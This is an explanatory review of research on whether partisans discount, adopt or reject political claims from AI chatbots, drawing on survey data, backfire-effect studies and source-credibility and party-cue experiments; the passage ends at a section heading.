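# When partisan users discount or adopt political claims from AI systems

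## The question and how it is studied

Party loyalty affects how people judge political information, and some of that information now comes from AI chatbots, conversational systems such as ChatGPT or Grok that are built on large language models. Some users think these chatbots favour the other party. Political scientists, psychologists and computer scientists have begun to test how this suspicion affects users. Users might reject what a chatbot tells them, as people can when a claim is labelled as coming from the opposing party, or they might only give it less weight.

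Suppose a Republican and a Democrat ask the same chatbot whether tax cuts pay for themselves through economic growth. Both are told that growth usually brings back some of the lost revenue but not all of it. The Republican doesn't welcome this answer and has heard that liberals built the chatbot, which gives him an excuse to dismiss it. The Democrat has heard that the chatbot's maker is close to Republican politicians, and could find the answer more convincing because it goes against the bias she expected.

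A *partisan* is a person who identifies with or leans toward a political party, and most of the evidence concerns US Democrats and Republicans. Two experiments on "Republicans" can include rather different people, depending on whether the researchers count leaners. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center report by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that 28% of US adults identified as Republicans and 27% as Democrats. In a follow-up question, another 18% leaned Republican and 22% leaned Democratic. Partisans therefore make up more than nine in ten adults if leaners are counted and a little over half if they are not.

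A *source cue* is information about who is speaking rather than what the message contains, such as the name ChatGPT above a reply or a line stating that an AI wrote it. A *party cue* is a source cue that ties the message to a political party. *Perceived partisanship* is a user's belief that an AI system favours one party, whether or not it does. *Slant* is a lean that researchers or raters find in the answers themselves. A user's trust in a chatbot may not match its slant.

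### Four possible responses

The Republican's belief in the chatbot's claim can be put on a scale from 0 (certain it is false) to 100 (certain it is true). In this example, which uses invented numbers, the Republican starts at 30, and the same answer from a politically neutral source would have moved them to 40.

| Response | Belief before | Belief after | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 30 | 40 | +10 |
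| Discount | 30 | 34 | +4 |
| Ignore | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Backfire | 30 | 25 | −5 |

Users adopt a claim when their beliefs move toward it. Discounting is a weaker form of adoption, in which beliefs move toward the claim but less than they would have if it had come from a neutral source. Users who ignore a claim don't change their beliefs. Backfire occurs when seeing a claim moves users' beliefs away from it. The next section covers whether this is common.

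Much of the public worry about AI and politics concerns the last row, but discounting alone can widen the gap between the parties. Suppose the Democrat starts at 70, takes the answer at full value and ends at 78, while the Republican starts at 30, discounts it and ends at 34. Both have moved toward the claim, but the gap between them has grown from 40 points to 44. If the Republican had also taken the answer at full value, the gap would have shrunk to 38.

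*Attenuation* is the usual measure of how much a cue or a warning weakens persuasion:

attenuation = (1 − movement with the cue ÷ movement without the cue) × 100%

For the discounting Republican, that gives (1 − 4 ÷ 10) × 100%, or 60%. An attenuation of 0% means that the cue made no difference, and 100% means that it eliminated the effect. Anything above 100% means that the message backfired, as in the last row of the table, where the figure is 150%. A negative attenuation means that the cue made the message more persuasive, as it might for the Democrat. Readers need the raw movements as well as the percentage, because a cue that cuts persuasion from 2 points to 1 has an attenuation of 50%, yet few people would notice the difference.

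### Survey experiments

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments. Researchers recruit hundreds or thousands of people, usually online, randomly assign each person a version of a text, and then ask everyone the same questions.

Pollsters also use random assignment. In its February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) randomly assigned panelists to one of two forms. The 2,555 people with the first form answered questions about Claude, Copilot and Character.ai, and the 2,564 with the second answered questions about Gemini, Meta AI and Grok. Because assignment was random, each half resembled the whole panel in age, party and schooling, and also in traits that Pew did not measure. Pew could therefore use one half's answers to estimate figures for all adults, such as the 24% who used Gemini. In an experiment, the randomly assigned groups read different texts and answer the same questions.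 If their beliefs then differ by more than chance would produce, the texts caused the difference.

An experiment on the tax question would need three groups of Republicans. Suppose those who read nothing about taxes average 30 on the scale, those who read the chatbot's answer average 40, and those who read the same answer below a notice that the chatbot leans Democratic average 34. Researchers use the term *control group* for either of the first two, so a reader has to check which one they mean. The labelled answer persuaded by 4 points compared with reading nothing, but its average is 6 points lower than that of the answer without the notice. That negative difference is easy to mistake for backfire.

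A neutral version is also hard to write, because some Republicans in the second group were already sure before the study that chatbots are liberal. For them, the experiment measures only what the notice adds to that belief, so the result will tend to understate the full effect of perceived partisanship.

Averages also don't show how individuals responded. The 4-point movement in the third group could mean that everyone discounted the answer, that 40% adopted it in full and the rest ignored it, or that 60% moved up 10 points while 40% moved down 5. Each person sees only one version, so researchers can't observe how the same person would have responded to the other. Asking for beliefs before and after the text helps, but people's answers to the same question vary slightly from one minute to the next, so one participant's drop from 30 to 25 may only reflect that variation.

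Researchers report the size of an effect either in the units of the original measure or in standard deviations. On a 0–100 scale, the original units are points. When the outcome is a share of people, they are percentage points, so a rise in support from 40% to 46% is 6 percentage points, or 15 per cent of the starting level. To compare studies that used different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If beliefs about tax cuts have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 10-point movement is 0.4 standard deviations. The two units can give quite different impressions of the same effect. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton University audit of how ChatGPT tailors its answers to the user, the main difference was 0.12 standard deviations,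 or roughly 0.1 points on a seven-point scale.

Many researchers also *preregister* their experiments, which means they file a public, dated plan stating the hypotheses, sample size and analysis before they collect any data. The plan keeps them from trying many analyses and publishing only the one that worked. The temptation is greatest when there are many subgroups to compare. At the usual 5% threshold, 20 independent comparisons in data with no real effects have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result.

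Even a preregistered gap between subgroups is weaker evidence than a difference between randomized groups. Suppose the notice reduces the chatbot's persuasive effect by 6 points among Republicans and 2 points among Democrats. Because party was not randomly assigned, the 4-point gap could instead come from differences between Republicans and Democrats in age, religion, experience with chatbots or initial position on the scale. The same problem affects comparisons between users who already think a chatbot is biased and users who do not, since the first group may be more distrustful in general.

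Party gaps also change over time. Gottfried and colleagues found that in 2026, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In 2024, the figures were 54% for Democrats and 70% for Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, which seems a likelier explanation for the reversal than any lasting difference in how the two parties' supporters think about machines.

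Estimates of subgroup gaps are also noisier. In an experiment with 2,000 people in two equal groups and a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 2.2 points either way. If researchers split the same people evenly by party and compare the effect of the notice in each party, the margin on that comparison is about 4.4 points, which is more than the 4-point gap in the example. Getting it back down to 2.2 would take 8,000 people.

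### How many people ask AI about politics

Estimates of the share of US adults using AI for election information in 2026 range from 8% to 40%. In a Pew survey of 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about that autumn's midterm elections (Van Green 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). In a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a figure of 40%, from the Carter Center and the National Conference on Citizenship, a civic nonprofit, for adults who have used AI for election-related information. It attributes the difference from Pew's 8% to how the question is asked.

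Several differences in wording would make AP-NORC's figure higher than Pew's. Pew asked what people were doing at the time, while AP-NORC also counted those who only planned to use AI. Pew asked about chatbots and AP-NORC about AI, which can include the machine-written summaries at the top of search results. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten adults read those summaries, and someone who had read one about a Senate candidate could truthfully answer yes to AP-NORC and no to Pew. The topic matters too. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 survey of 1,000 people, asked about using chatbots to learn about politics in general, and about 56% never did so, while more than 40% did. Wording may not explain the whole gap, since the sample or timing could have contributed, and the Princeton post does not quote the question behind the 40%.

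Surveys that ask about intentions produce different figures. In a May 2026 survey by the polling firm Change Research, 15% of registered voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, according to caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*. The corresponding figures were 68% for news articles and 62% for conversations with friends, family or colleagues. In AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023), 14% of adults said they were at least somewhat likely to use AI for information about the 2024 presidential election.

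Survey percentages may cover all adults or only chatbot users, and the two are easy to confuse. About half of US adults use chatbots, so Pew's 8% of adults is also 15% of chatbot users. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) gave 42% as the share of users who search for information with chatbots, but in Pew's tables that is the share of all adults, and the share of users is 86%. Only 13% of adults get news from chatbots.

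Pew's respondents who used chatbots for election information mostly wanted facts. Of this group, 76% looked for candidates' positions and 71% checked things they had heard or read elsewhere, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a report by the local news site FingerLakes1.com. Fewer, 40%, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. These percentages come from 427 people, so their margin of error is up to 5.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the full sample.

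NPR reported that Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter, spent hours one evening in September going through a ballot with ChatGPT. He told the chatbot that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and then asked about the Senate candidates issue by issue.

Younger adults make up much of the group that uses chatbots for election information, with 11% of those under 50 having done so, compared with 4% of older people. Survey experiments show a chatbot's answer to whoever is in the sample, including many who would never have asked for one. Their averages estimate the effect of everyone in the sample reading the answer, which can differ from the effect on people who now choose to ask.

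## Rejecting, discounting and the backfire effect

Most of the evidence on backfire comes from experiments with fact-checks. Like an unwelcome answer from a chatbot, a fact-check can present a partisan with a factual statement that is awkward for their side. Researchers usually measure belief in a falsehood and test whether a correction lowers it. Adopting the correction therefore lowers the score and backfire raises it, the reverse of the tax example above.

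### What counts as backfire

In their review *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) use the term only when a correction leaves people believing a falsehood more than they did before, or more than similar people who never saw the correction. This excludes people who discount or ignore a correction and people whose improvement fades. If a group's average belief in a falsehood falls from 60 out of 100 to 40 and climbs back to 57 within a month, the correction worked and then wore off, which psychologists call belief regression. The average would have to rise above 60 to suggest backfire.

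Even then, researchers need an uncorrected group, because beliefs also change for other reasons. If a politician repeats the falsehood during the study, belief in the uncorrected group might rise from 60 to 70. If belief in the corrected group rises from 60 to 65 over the same period, the correction lowered belief by 5 points relative to the uncorrected group.

Some authors use "backfire" more loosely, to include unwanted side effects other than a rise in belief in a false claim. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, which tests short videos that teach viewers to spot manipulation, uses it for lower confidence in spotting manipulation and more willingness to share some manipulative posts.

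Psychologists have proposed two mechanisms for the backfire effect. In *worldview backfire*, the correction threatens a belief that matters to a person's politics or identity. The person searches their memory for objections and ends up with more reasons for the old belief than before. *Familiarity backfire* comes from repetition, not party loyalty. A correction such as "apricot seeds do not cure cancer" repeats the words "apricot seeds" and "cancer", and people tend to judge familiar statements as true. They may later remember the link and forget the "not".

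Familiarity backfire has little support. Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of ten studies in which corrections worked about equally well whether or not they repeated the falsehood. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker and colleagues (2023) reran a 2017 experiment in which corrections had seemed to strengthen myths about vaccines. They added a correction that only listed the myths and labelled them as myths, because it gives readers little else to remember. None of the corrections raised belief in the myths, either immediately or a week later, according to *Misinformation lingers in memory*, a FORRT database entry on replications of the 2017 study. For partisans who distrust a chatbot, the relevant effect is worldview backfire.

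### The original experiments

Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, brought worldview backfire to wide attention. In autumn 2005, 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the US Midwest read a mock Associated Press story about a campaign speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. A randomly chosen group also read that a CIA report had found no stockpiles of banned weapons in Iraq and no programme to make them at the time of the invasion. All of them then rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them just before US troops arrived.

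In spring 2006, Nyhan and Reifler tested another 197 students on three topics. One was Bush's claim that his tax cuts had increased government revenue, which is similar to the claim in the tax example above. The correction stated that revenue had fallen for three years after the first cuts. The table shows the share of students who agreed with the false or unsupported claim in the two experiments where corrections backfired.

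| Claim | Group | No correction | Correction | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq had banned weapons (2005) | Conservatives | 32% | 64% | 33 |
| Iraq had banned weapons (2005) | Everyone else | 22% | 13% | 97 |
| Tax cuts raised revenue (2006) | Conservatives | 36% | 67% | 60 |
| Tax cuts raised revenue (2006) | Everyone else | 31% | 28% | 136 |

Across all the students in 2005, the correction had no detectable effect. The backfire appeared when Nyhan and Reifler let the effect vary with ideology, which they scored from −3 (very liberal) to +3 (very conservative). Their estimate, in points on the five-point agreement scale, was:

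effect of the correction = 0.24 + 0.36 × ideology

This gives a drop of about 0.8 points in agreement with the falsehood for a very liberal student and a rise of about 1.3 points for a very conservative one.

Nyhan and Reifler thought distrust of the press was unlikely to explain why conservatives moved away from the correction. A reader who distrusts a source should ignore it and keep the same view, so they attributed the shift to counterarguing. In 2006 they also tested for distrust by putting either the *New York Times* or FoxNews.com at the top of the stories. The source made no significant difference to how well the corrections worked, though they suspected that a masthead was too subtle a cue.

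In another 2006 experiment, the students read a similar correction about Iraq, and conservatives became *less* likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. Nyhan and Reifler looked for remaining resistance among students who called Iraq the country's most important problem, and found that the correction had failed among the eight conservatives in that group. The third topic was a misperception more likely among liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research. That correction worked on centrists and conservatives but had no significant effect on liberals. Counting a further experiment reported only in a footnote, backfire appeared in two of five experiments, as Nyhan (2021) later stressed in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*.

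The subgroups were also small. If the 33 conservatives in the first experiment split evenly between the two versions, the jump from 32% to 64% amounts to about five students. With groups of 16 or 17, the margin of error on that gap is also about 32 percentage points. The regression is stronger evidence because it uses all 130 students and the full five-point scale, but its estimate for strong conservatives still depends on a few people.

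### The replications

Wood and Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016) was the largest attempt to replicate the effect. Over five experiments, they showed more than 10,100 people misleading statements by politicians of both parties on 52 issues, with or without a correction. They chose issues where they expected people to resist correction, and ran some of the experiments during the presidential primaries. None of the corrections backfired. Liberals moved significantly toward the facts on 85% of issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%, according to *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), a summary of the paper on the psychology blog Mind Hacks.

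An earlier version of the paper, with 36 issues and 8,100 people, did contain one case of backfire, on Iraq's weapons. Wood told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that it appeared with a convoluted question but not with a simpler one. In the same interview, Wood and Porter described a milder partisan pattern. People were especially quick to accept a correction that contradicted the other side, while those who disliked a correction discounted it, on average still moving part of the way. Wood and Porter also found that corrected and uncorrected groups held the same policy preferences, so people could accept a fact without changing their opinion.

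Haglin (2017), in *The limitations of the backfire effect*, revisited Nyhan and Reifler's 2015 experiment on flu vaccination. The apparent backfire in that experiment was in what people worried about side effects intended to do, not in what they believed. Haglin used the same methods and vaccine questions and, according to Swire-Thompson and colleagues, found no evidence of backfire.

Unwelcome information includes policy arguments as well as fact-checks, and chatbots produce both. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018; journal version 2020) tested evidence and arguments on three contested issues. In the first experiment, about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, 2,122 people from a nationally representative panel saw graphs suggesting that gun laws do or do not reduce gun deaths. Most attitudes barely moved, but among people who already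 favoured stricter laws, support fell by 7 or 8 percentage points after they saw evidence against such laws.

In the second, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Opponents of an increase who saw two videos in favour rated an increase about 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale than opponents who saw one video from each side. Supporters who saw two videos against an increase wanted a federal minimum $1.70 lower than supporters who saw one of each. At least ten days later, the effects were smaller but still present.

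The third experiment adapted a classic 1979 study in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence and reported growing further apart. Guess and Coppock varied the evidence, from two studies finding that executions deter crime to two finding the reverse. Belief in deterrence differed by about one point on a seven-point scale between participants shown these two extremes, among both supporters and opponents. Support for the death penalty differed by 0.68 points among supporters but only about a third as much among opponents (0.23 points, as corrected in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*).

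Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information. The other was tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### How noise can look like backfire

Swire-Thompson and colleagues suggested that some teams found backfire effects that others could not reproduce because many studies measured belief with one question, and answers to a single question vary from day to day. In the experiments they reviewed, 37% of single-question measures showed backfire, compared with 8% of measures that combined several questions.

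Suppose everyone's underlying belief in a false claim is 3 out of 10 at the start of a study, but on any day each person is equally likely to answer 1, 3 or 5. A correction then lowers everyone's underlying belief to 2, so the later answers are equally likely to be 0, 2 or 4. The table shows the change from the first answer to the later one.

| First answer | Later answer 0 | Later answer 2 | Later answer 4 |
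|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| 5 | −5 | −3 | −1 |

One of the nine combinations is a rise of two points or more, so the correction seems to have backfired for about 11% of people, even though it worked on every one of them. Among those who first answered 1, the average rises from 1 to 2, and a researcher who singled them out could report that corrections backfire among sceptics of the falsehood. Their average rises because their first answers were unusually low and their later answers were more typical, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*.

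Comparison with an uncorrected group shows that the apparent backfire is an illusion. That group's true belief stays at 3, so people who first answered 1 can later answer 3 or 5, and people who first answered 3 can later answer 5. Three of the nine combinations, or 33%, are therefore rises of two points or more. The corrected group's lower figure of 11% suggests that the correction worked.

*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which people rated their belief in 21 false statements from 0 to 10, then rated them again three weeks later. In the first experiment, with 388 people, an average of 24% of the uncorrected group raised their belief in a given statement by at least two points, compared with 13% of the corrected group. In both experiments, no statement had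 significantly more such increases in the corrected group than in the uncorrected group.

The 2022 experiments also tested what made some statements look more prone to backfire. The best predictor was how inconsistently people who received no correction answered the question on the two occasions. A statement's reliability correlated with its backfire rate at −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. Statements that people considered important or had believed strongly were no more likely to backfire, although the worldview account predicts that they would be.

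Regression to the mean can't explain Nyhan and Reifler's results, since they questioned each student only once, after the article. The risks in that design are small subgroups and researchers' freedom to choose them. Swire-Thompson and colleagues list the groups in which later studies reported worldview backfire: parents with the least favourable views of vaccines, people worried about side effects, Republicans, Republicans with a high interest in politics, and politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin. If a single mechanism caused backfire, the same kind of person should show it more consistently.

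### The case for a limited effect

Few researchers now argue that corrections usually backfire. Nieman Lab, reporting on a study of fact-checks from partisan sources, described general agreement that backfire sometimes happens but disagreement about how often. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues name Autry and Duarte, and Schwarz and Jalbert, as researchers who still consider the effect real.

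Guess and Coppock accept one argument for the backfire effect, that averages can hide people who moved the wrong way. They looked for hidden backfire by comparing the spread of opinions in each group, which grows when some people move up and others move down. They found no consistent increase, but the test is weak. In the earlier example, 60% of readers move up 10 points and 40% move down 5. If the initial standard deviation is 25 points and the two kinds of reader start from similar positions, it rises only to about 26, a change that an experiment with 1,000 people in each group would usually miss.

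Another argument is that the replications tested the wrong issues or came at the wrong time. Porter suggested to Poynter that the Iraq war might have been unusually likely to provoke backfire because a fiercely partisan administration drove it and people felt strongly about it for years. Nyhan and Reifler similarly suggested that they failed to repeat their result in 2006 because conservatives nationally had come to rate the war as less important. This is possible, but it would make the claim much narrower. It also fits poorly with the 2022 finding that importance did not predict backfire, although that study compared statements and did not look for the most committed individuals.

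The third argument concerns corrections of claims people have never heard. Autry and Duarte found that such a correction, on its own, could leave people relying more on the falsehood. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, also saw a small effect of this kind in their first experiment, which tested people after a week. They preregistered a second experiment to reproduce it, and overall found that such corrections did not generally raise belief. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* proposes that Autry and Duarte's corrections struck readers as odd. People normally deny things that someone has alleged, so an unprompted denial may suggest that the allegation had some basis. The paper did not test this directly. If this explanation is right, the finding would matter for a chatbot that volunteers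 a denial, but not for one that answers a question about a rumour.

Recent work has mostly moved on from asking whether corrections backfire. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of ways to reduce the harm from misinformation, places detailed refutation among the best-supported methods. Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, start from the finding that corrections reduce false beliefs and study what makes the improvement last. Another review, *From emergence to amplification*, cites two earlier reviews that found no backfire risk, but it also raises the concern that fact-checks and media-literacy tips can make people more suspicious of all information, true or false, as Hoes and colleagues found. People who respond this way may discount accurate information they read later, even though they don't believe the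 falsehood more.

### Why false beliefs last

Many people still believe claims that journalists have debunked, which is puzzling if corrections work. In 2015, 42% of Americans and 51% of Republicans still thought that US troops had found banned weapons in Iraq. In a 2021 article, Nyhan tries to explain this without relying on the backfire effect, and he criticizes how others had used his own findings. News outlets had treated two results from five experiments on students as proof that facts do not matter.

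His explanation has three parts. First, corrections fade. In April 2011, Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate to answer the false claim that he was born abroad. The share of Americans who believed he was born in the United States rose immediately but had returned to its earlier level by 2012. Second, corrections often miss the people who need them. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of those who had read a debunked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Third, politicians and friendly media keep repeating the falsehood, so a person who reads one correction might then hear the original claim from their own party every week.

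Whether corrections backfire or their effects fade affects how to respond to false beliefs. If corrections backfired, fact-checkers would do better to stay silent. If their effects fade, people need to hear corrections more often and from sources they trust, and politicians need reasons to stop repeating false claims. Nyhan cites Donald Trump's 2016 disavowal of the myth about Barack Obama's birthplace, which seems to have reduced belief in it.

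### What to expect from AI claims

Suppose a Republican gets an unwelcome answer from a chatbot that he thinks favours Democrats. Distrust alone can reduce the weight he gives the answer from 1 to as little as 0, but it can't make the weight negative, which is the point Nyhan and Reifler made about the press. In the tax example, discounting the answer corresponds to a weight of 0.4 and ignoring it to a weight of 0. To end up further from the chatbot's answer than he started, he would have to come up with arguments that strengthen his old view, or treat the answer as evidence for the opposite. The second can be reasonable if a source has a record of deceiving people, and a later section discusses that case.

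The fact-check experiments suggest that discounting is the most likely response, followed by no change at all. They also suggest that his belief about tax revenue will move more than his opinion of tax cuts, and that some of the movement will fade. Chatbots may reach people more easily because users come to them with questions. But according to the Pew figures above, only about 6% of US adults were using them to check election information they had come across elsewhere.

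These experiments don't rule out backfire in other settings. Participants mostly read a short text and then answered questions, whereas chatbot users can reply, which might give them more opportunity to counterargue. Guess and Coppock also speculated that evidence could push people's views further apart in settings where the two sides routinely insult each other. A later section covers experiments that test for backfire more directly by presenting a chatbot as partisan.

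A report of backfire from an AI experiment would still need strong support. Wood and Porter found no backfire on any of 52 issues, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% of issues, if theirs were typical. Suppose the true rate is 2%. Of 1,000 experiments on different issues, 20 would then involve real backfire, and well-designed studies might detect 16 of them. If the AI's message had no effect in the other 980, about 24 of those (2.5%) would still show a significant result in the backfire direction by chance. Roughly three in five reports of backfire would be false alarms, even before anyone searched through subgroups. A convincing report would need a group that never saw the AI's claim, several questions for each belief, a subgroup that the researchers named in advance, and a second sample in which the same subgroup backfired again.

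## Party cues and the credibility of the source

In the experiments on corrections, participants mostly read news stories or fact-checks whose authors had no obvious party. A Republican who thinks a chatbot is liberal, by contrast, also has an opinion of the source. Since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have studied how such opinions affect persuasion, using several kinds of source cue that people often confuse with one another.

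### Three kinds of cue

With an *endorsement cue*, people learn where a party stands on a policy, for example that most House Democrats support a welfare bill. With a *messenger cue*, they learn which party the speaker belongs to, whatever the topic. *Credibility* is the audience's judgement of the speaker, and a psychology textbook from Macmillan divides it into expertise and trustworthiness. People can rate a speaker high on one and low on the other. For example, a Democrat might accept that a Republican senator knows the defence budget thoroughly but doubt that he describes it fairly.

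The belief that a chatbot is liberal is closest to a messenger cue, since it ties the speaker to one side without revealing any party's position on the question. But if the chatbot recommends a change to water rights that a Republican has never heard of, he may guess that Democrats support the change, which gives him an endorsement cue as well. On tax cuts, he already knows where both parties stand, so he learns nothing about their positions from the chatbot's perceived politics. He may also suspect that the chatbot leaves out awkward figures, which makes it seem less trustworthy to him but no less expert. A later section covers whether people credit machines with special expertise or objectivity.

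A messenger's party seems to affect trust much more than opinion. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, with messengers from either the reader's own party or the other one. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans' trust averaged 4.07 for a fellow Republican and 3.04 for a Democrat, a gap of about 1 point. Their support for the technology differed by only 0.37 points. Among Democrats, the gaps were 1.26 points in trust and 0.41 in support. If partisans respond to chatbots in the same way, a poll showing that Republicans distrust a chatbot would overstate how much less it persuades them.

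### Credibility, and how its effect fades

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students short articles on four disputed questions, such as whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publication, which the researchers varied while keeping the text the same. Some students saw the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer named under an article about whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, and others saw *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a survey five days earlier, 94% of students had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% had said the same of *Pravda*.

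Hovland and Weiss asked students for their opinions before they read the articles, right after, and four weeks later. The table shows the net change since the first survey, meaning the percentage of readers who moved toward the article's position minus the percentage who moved away. It covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions, each of whom read four articles.

| Topic | Trusted source: straight after | Trusted source: four weeks later | Distrusted source: straight after | Distrusted source: four weeks later |
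|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antihistamines | 22.6% | 16.1% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Atomic submarines | 36.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 13.9% |
| Steel shortage | 22.9% | 11.4% | −3.8% | 11.5% |
| Future of cinemas | 12.9% | 3.2% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| All four | 23.0% | 12.3% | 6.6% | 13.9% |

Attributing a text to a distrusted source instead of a trusted one cut the net opinion change measured immediately after reading from 23.0% to 6.6%, a drop of about 71%. *Pravda*, the source most like a hostile party, produced no net change. Only one distrusted source did worse, with a net change of −3.8%, or one reader out of 26.

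The source's name made little difference to what students learned. They answered 84% of factual questions correctly after reading a trusted source and 81.5% after reading a distrusted one. But they judged the same text differently depending on the name. They thought the conclusion was justified in 72% of cases when a trusted source agreed with their earlier view, and in 37% when a distrusted source disagreed with it.

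Four weeks later the gap between the sources had disappeared. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen, while agreement with the distrusted ones had risen, a pattern that psychologists call the *sleeper effect*. Hovland and Weiss thought that students still remembered much of the content but no longer connected it with the source when giving their opinion. Kelman and Hovland tested this idea in 1953 by reminding some listeners, three weeks after a talk, who had given it. Among those listeners, the source's influence returned.

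Discounting may last longer with a chatbot that people use every day, because they see its name each time they open it. Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when people associate a source so closely with a position that they think of the two together. A user who asks the same chatbot about taxes every week might be in that situation, whereas someone who saw a single AI summary could forget where the claim came from.

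Their 71% compares trusted sources with distrusted ones and includes no neutral source, so they could not tell how much the trusted names had added and how much the distrusted ones had taken away. The participants were also students in a classroom who had no choice about what to read. Later research broadly supports the basic result. In *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, a 2004 review of five decades of studies, Pornpitakpan concluded that credible sources usually persuade more. The advantage shrinks when people learn who the source is only after reading the message, and it can reverse when they already agree with the message.

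Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, in their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma*, asked when people should believe a speaker who might want to mislead them. In their theory, the listener must think that the speaker knows something useful and has a reason to reveal it. That reason can be shared interests, a penalty for lying or the risk that someone will check. In their laboratory experiments, people guessed the results of coin tosses they could not see, with advice from someone who could. They generally followed an adviser who earned money when they guessed correctly and ignored one who earned money when they guessed wrong. Threatening the second adviser with a fine or exposure for lying made the advice more persuasive. The theory implies that a chatbot could partly overcome a user's belief that its makers are on the other political side by citing sources the user can easily check.

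### When the party outweighs the policy

In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) reported the best-known experiments on endorsement cues, which recruited liberal and conservative students with strong feelings about welfare. In the first experiment, 48 liberals and 31 conservatives read an invented newspaper report about a state welfare proposal. The generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and included full medical insurance, food stamps and job training. The harsh version paid $250, offered no food stamps or training, and ended after 18 months. Some students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the proposal, and the others read the same percentages with the parties switched.

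The students rated the proposal higher when their own party supported it. On a seven-point scale, liberals gave it an average of 5.46 when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives gave it 5.49 with Republican support and 2.69 with Democratic support. Neither group's ratings depended significantly on whether the benefits were generous.

In a second experiment with 54 liberals, Cohen included groups who saw no party cue. These students preferred the generous policy to the harsh one, by 4.75 to 3.31. Others read either that Republicans backed the generous policy or that Democrats backed the harsh one, and they preferred the harsh policy by 5.00 to 3.20.

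Careless reading doesn't explain this. In the third experiment, students with and without a party cue reported reading equally carefully and remembered about the same number of details. In the fourth, 49 liberal students read about a job-training programme and wrote an editorial that they believed would reach policymakers. Among those given no cue, 76% wrote in favour of the programme, while 71% of those told that Democrats opposed it wrote against it. Their notes suggest that the cue changed their idea of the programme, because students who saw it were more likely to imagine menial work and less likely to imagine good wages.

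Students also denied that party had influenced them. When they rated the reasons for their opinion in the first experiment, they gave the details of the proposal 5.71 out of 7 and the views of typical Democrats or Republicans 3.25. Asking chatbot users whether a system's politics affected their judgement may be just as uninformative.

Evidence from outside the classroom also suggests that people follow party cues. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* cites work by Hill and Huber in which people moved closer to their party's position after learning how its members of Congress had voted.

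John Bullock argued in 2011 that people rely on parties partly because they usually know little about policies. In the two experiments in his article *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, participants read substantial information about a policy as well as party cues. The information affected their attitudes at least as much as the cues did, and the cues did not make them think less about the policy. A newer study by Ryan McKay and a colleague also found that clear policy information weakens party cues, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026). Encouraging participants to think harder did not measurably help. Warning people about party cues may work better. When Diogo Ferrari explained to partisans that party cues can lead them to support policies they would otherwise reject, the cues had less effect, according to the abstract in National Affairs'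 *Changing parties*.

Political conflict can strengthen party cues again. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested opinions on offshore drilling and on a proposal to give legal status to some immigrants who came to the United States as children. They varied the strength of the arguments on each side and whether participants read that the parties were far apart. Participants tended to follow the stronger argument unless they read that the parties were polarized. Those who did relied more on their party's endorsement and less on the quality of the arguments, and they were more confident in their opinions.

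### Persuasion despite the cue

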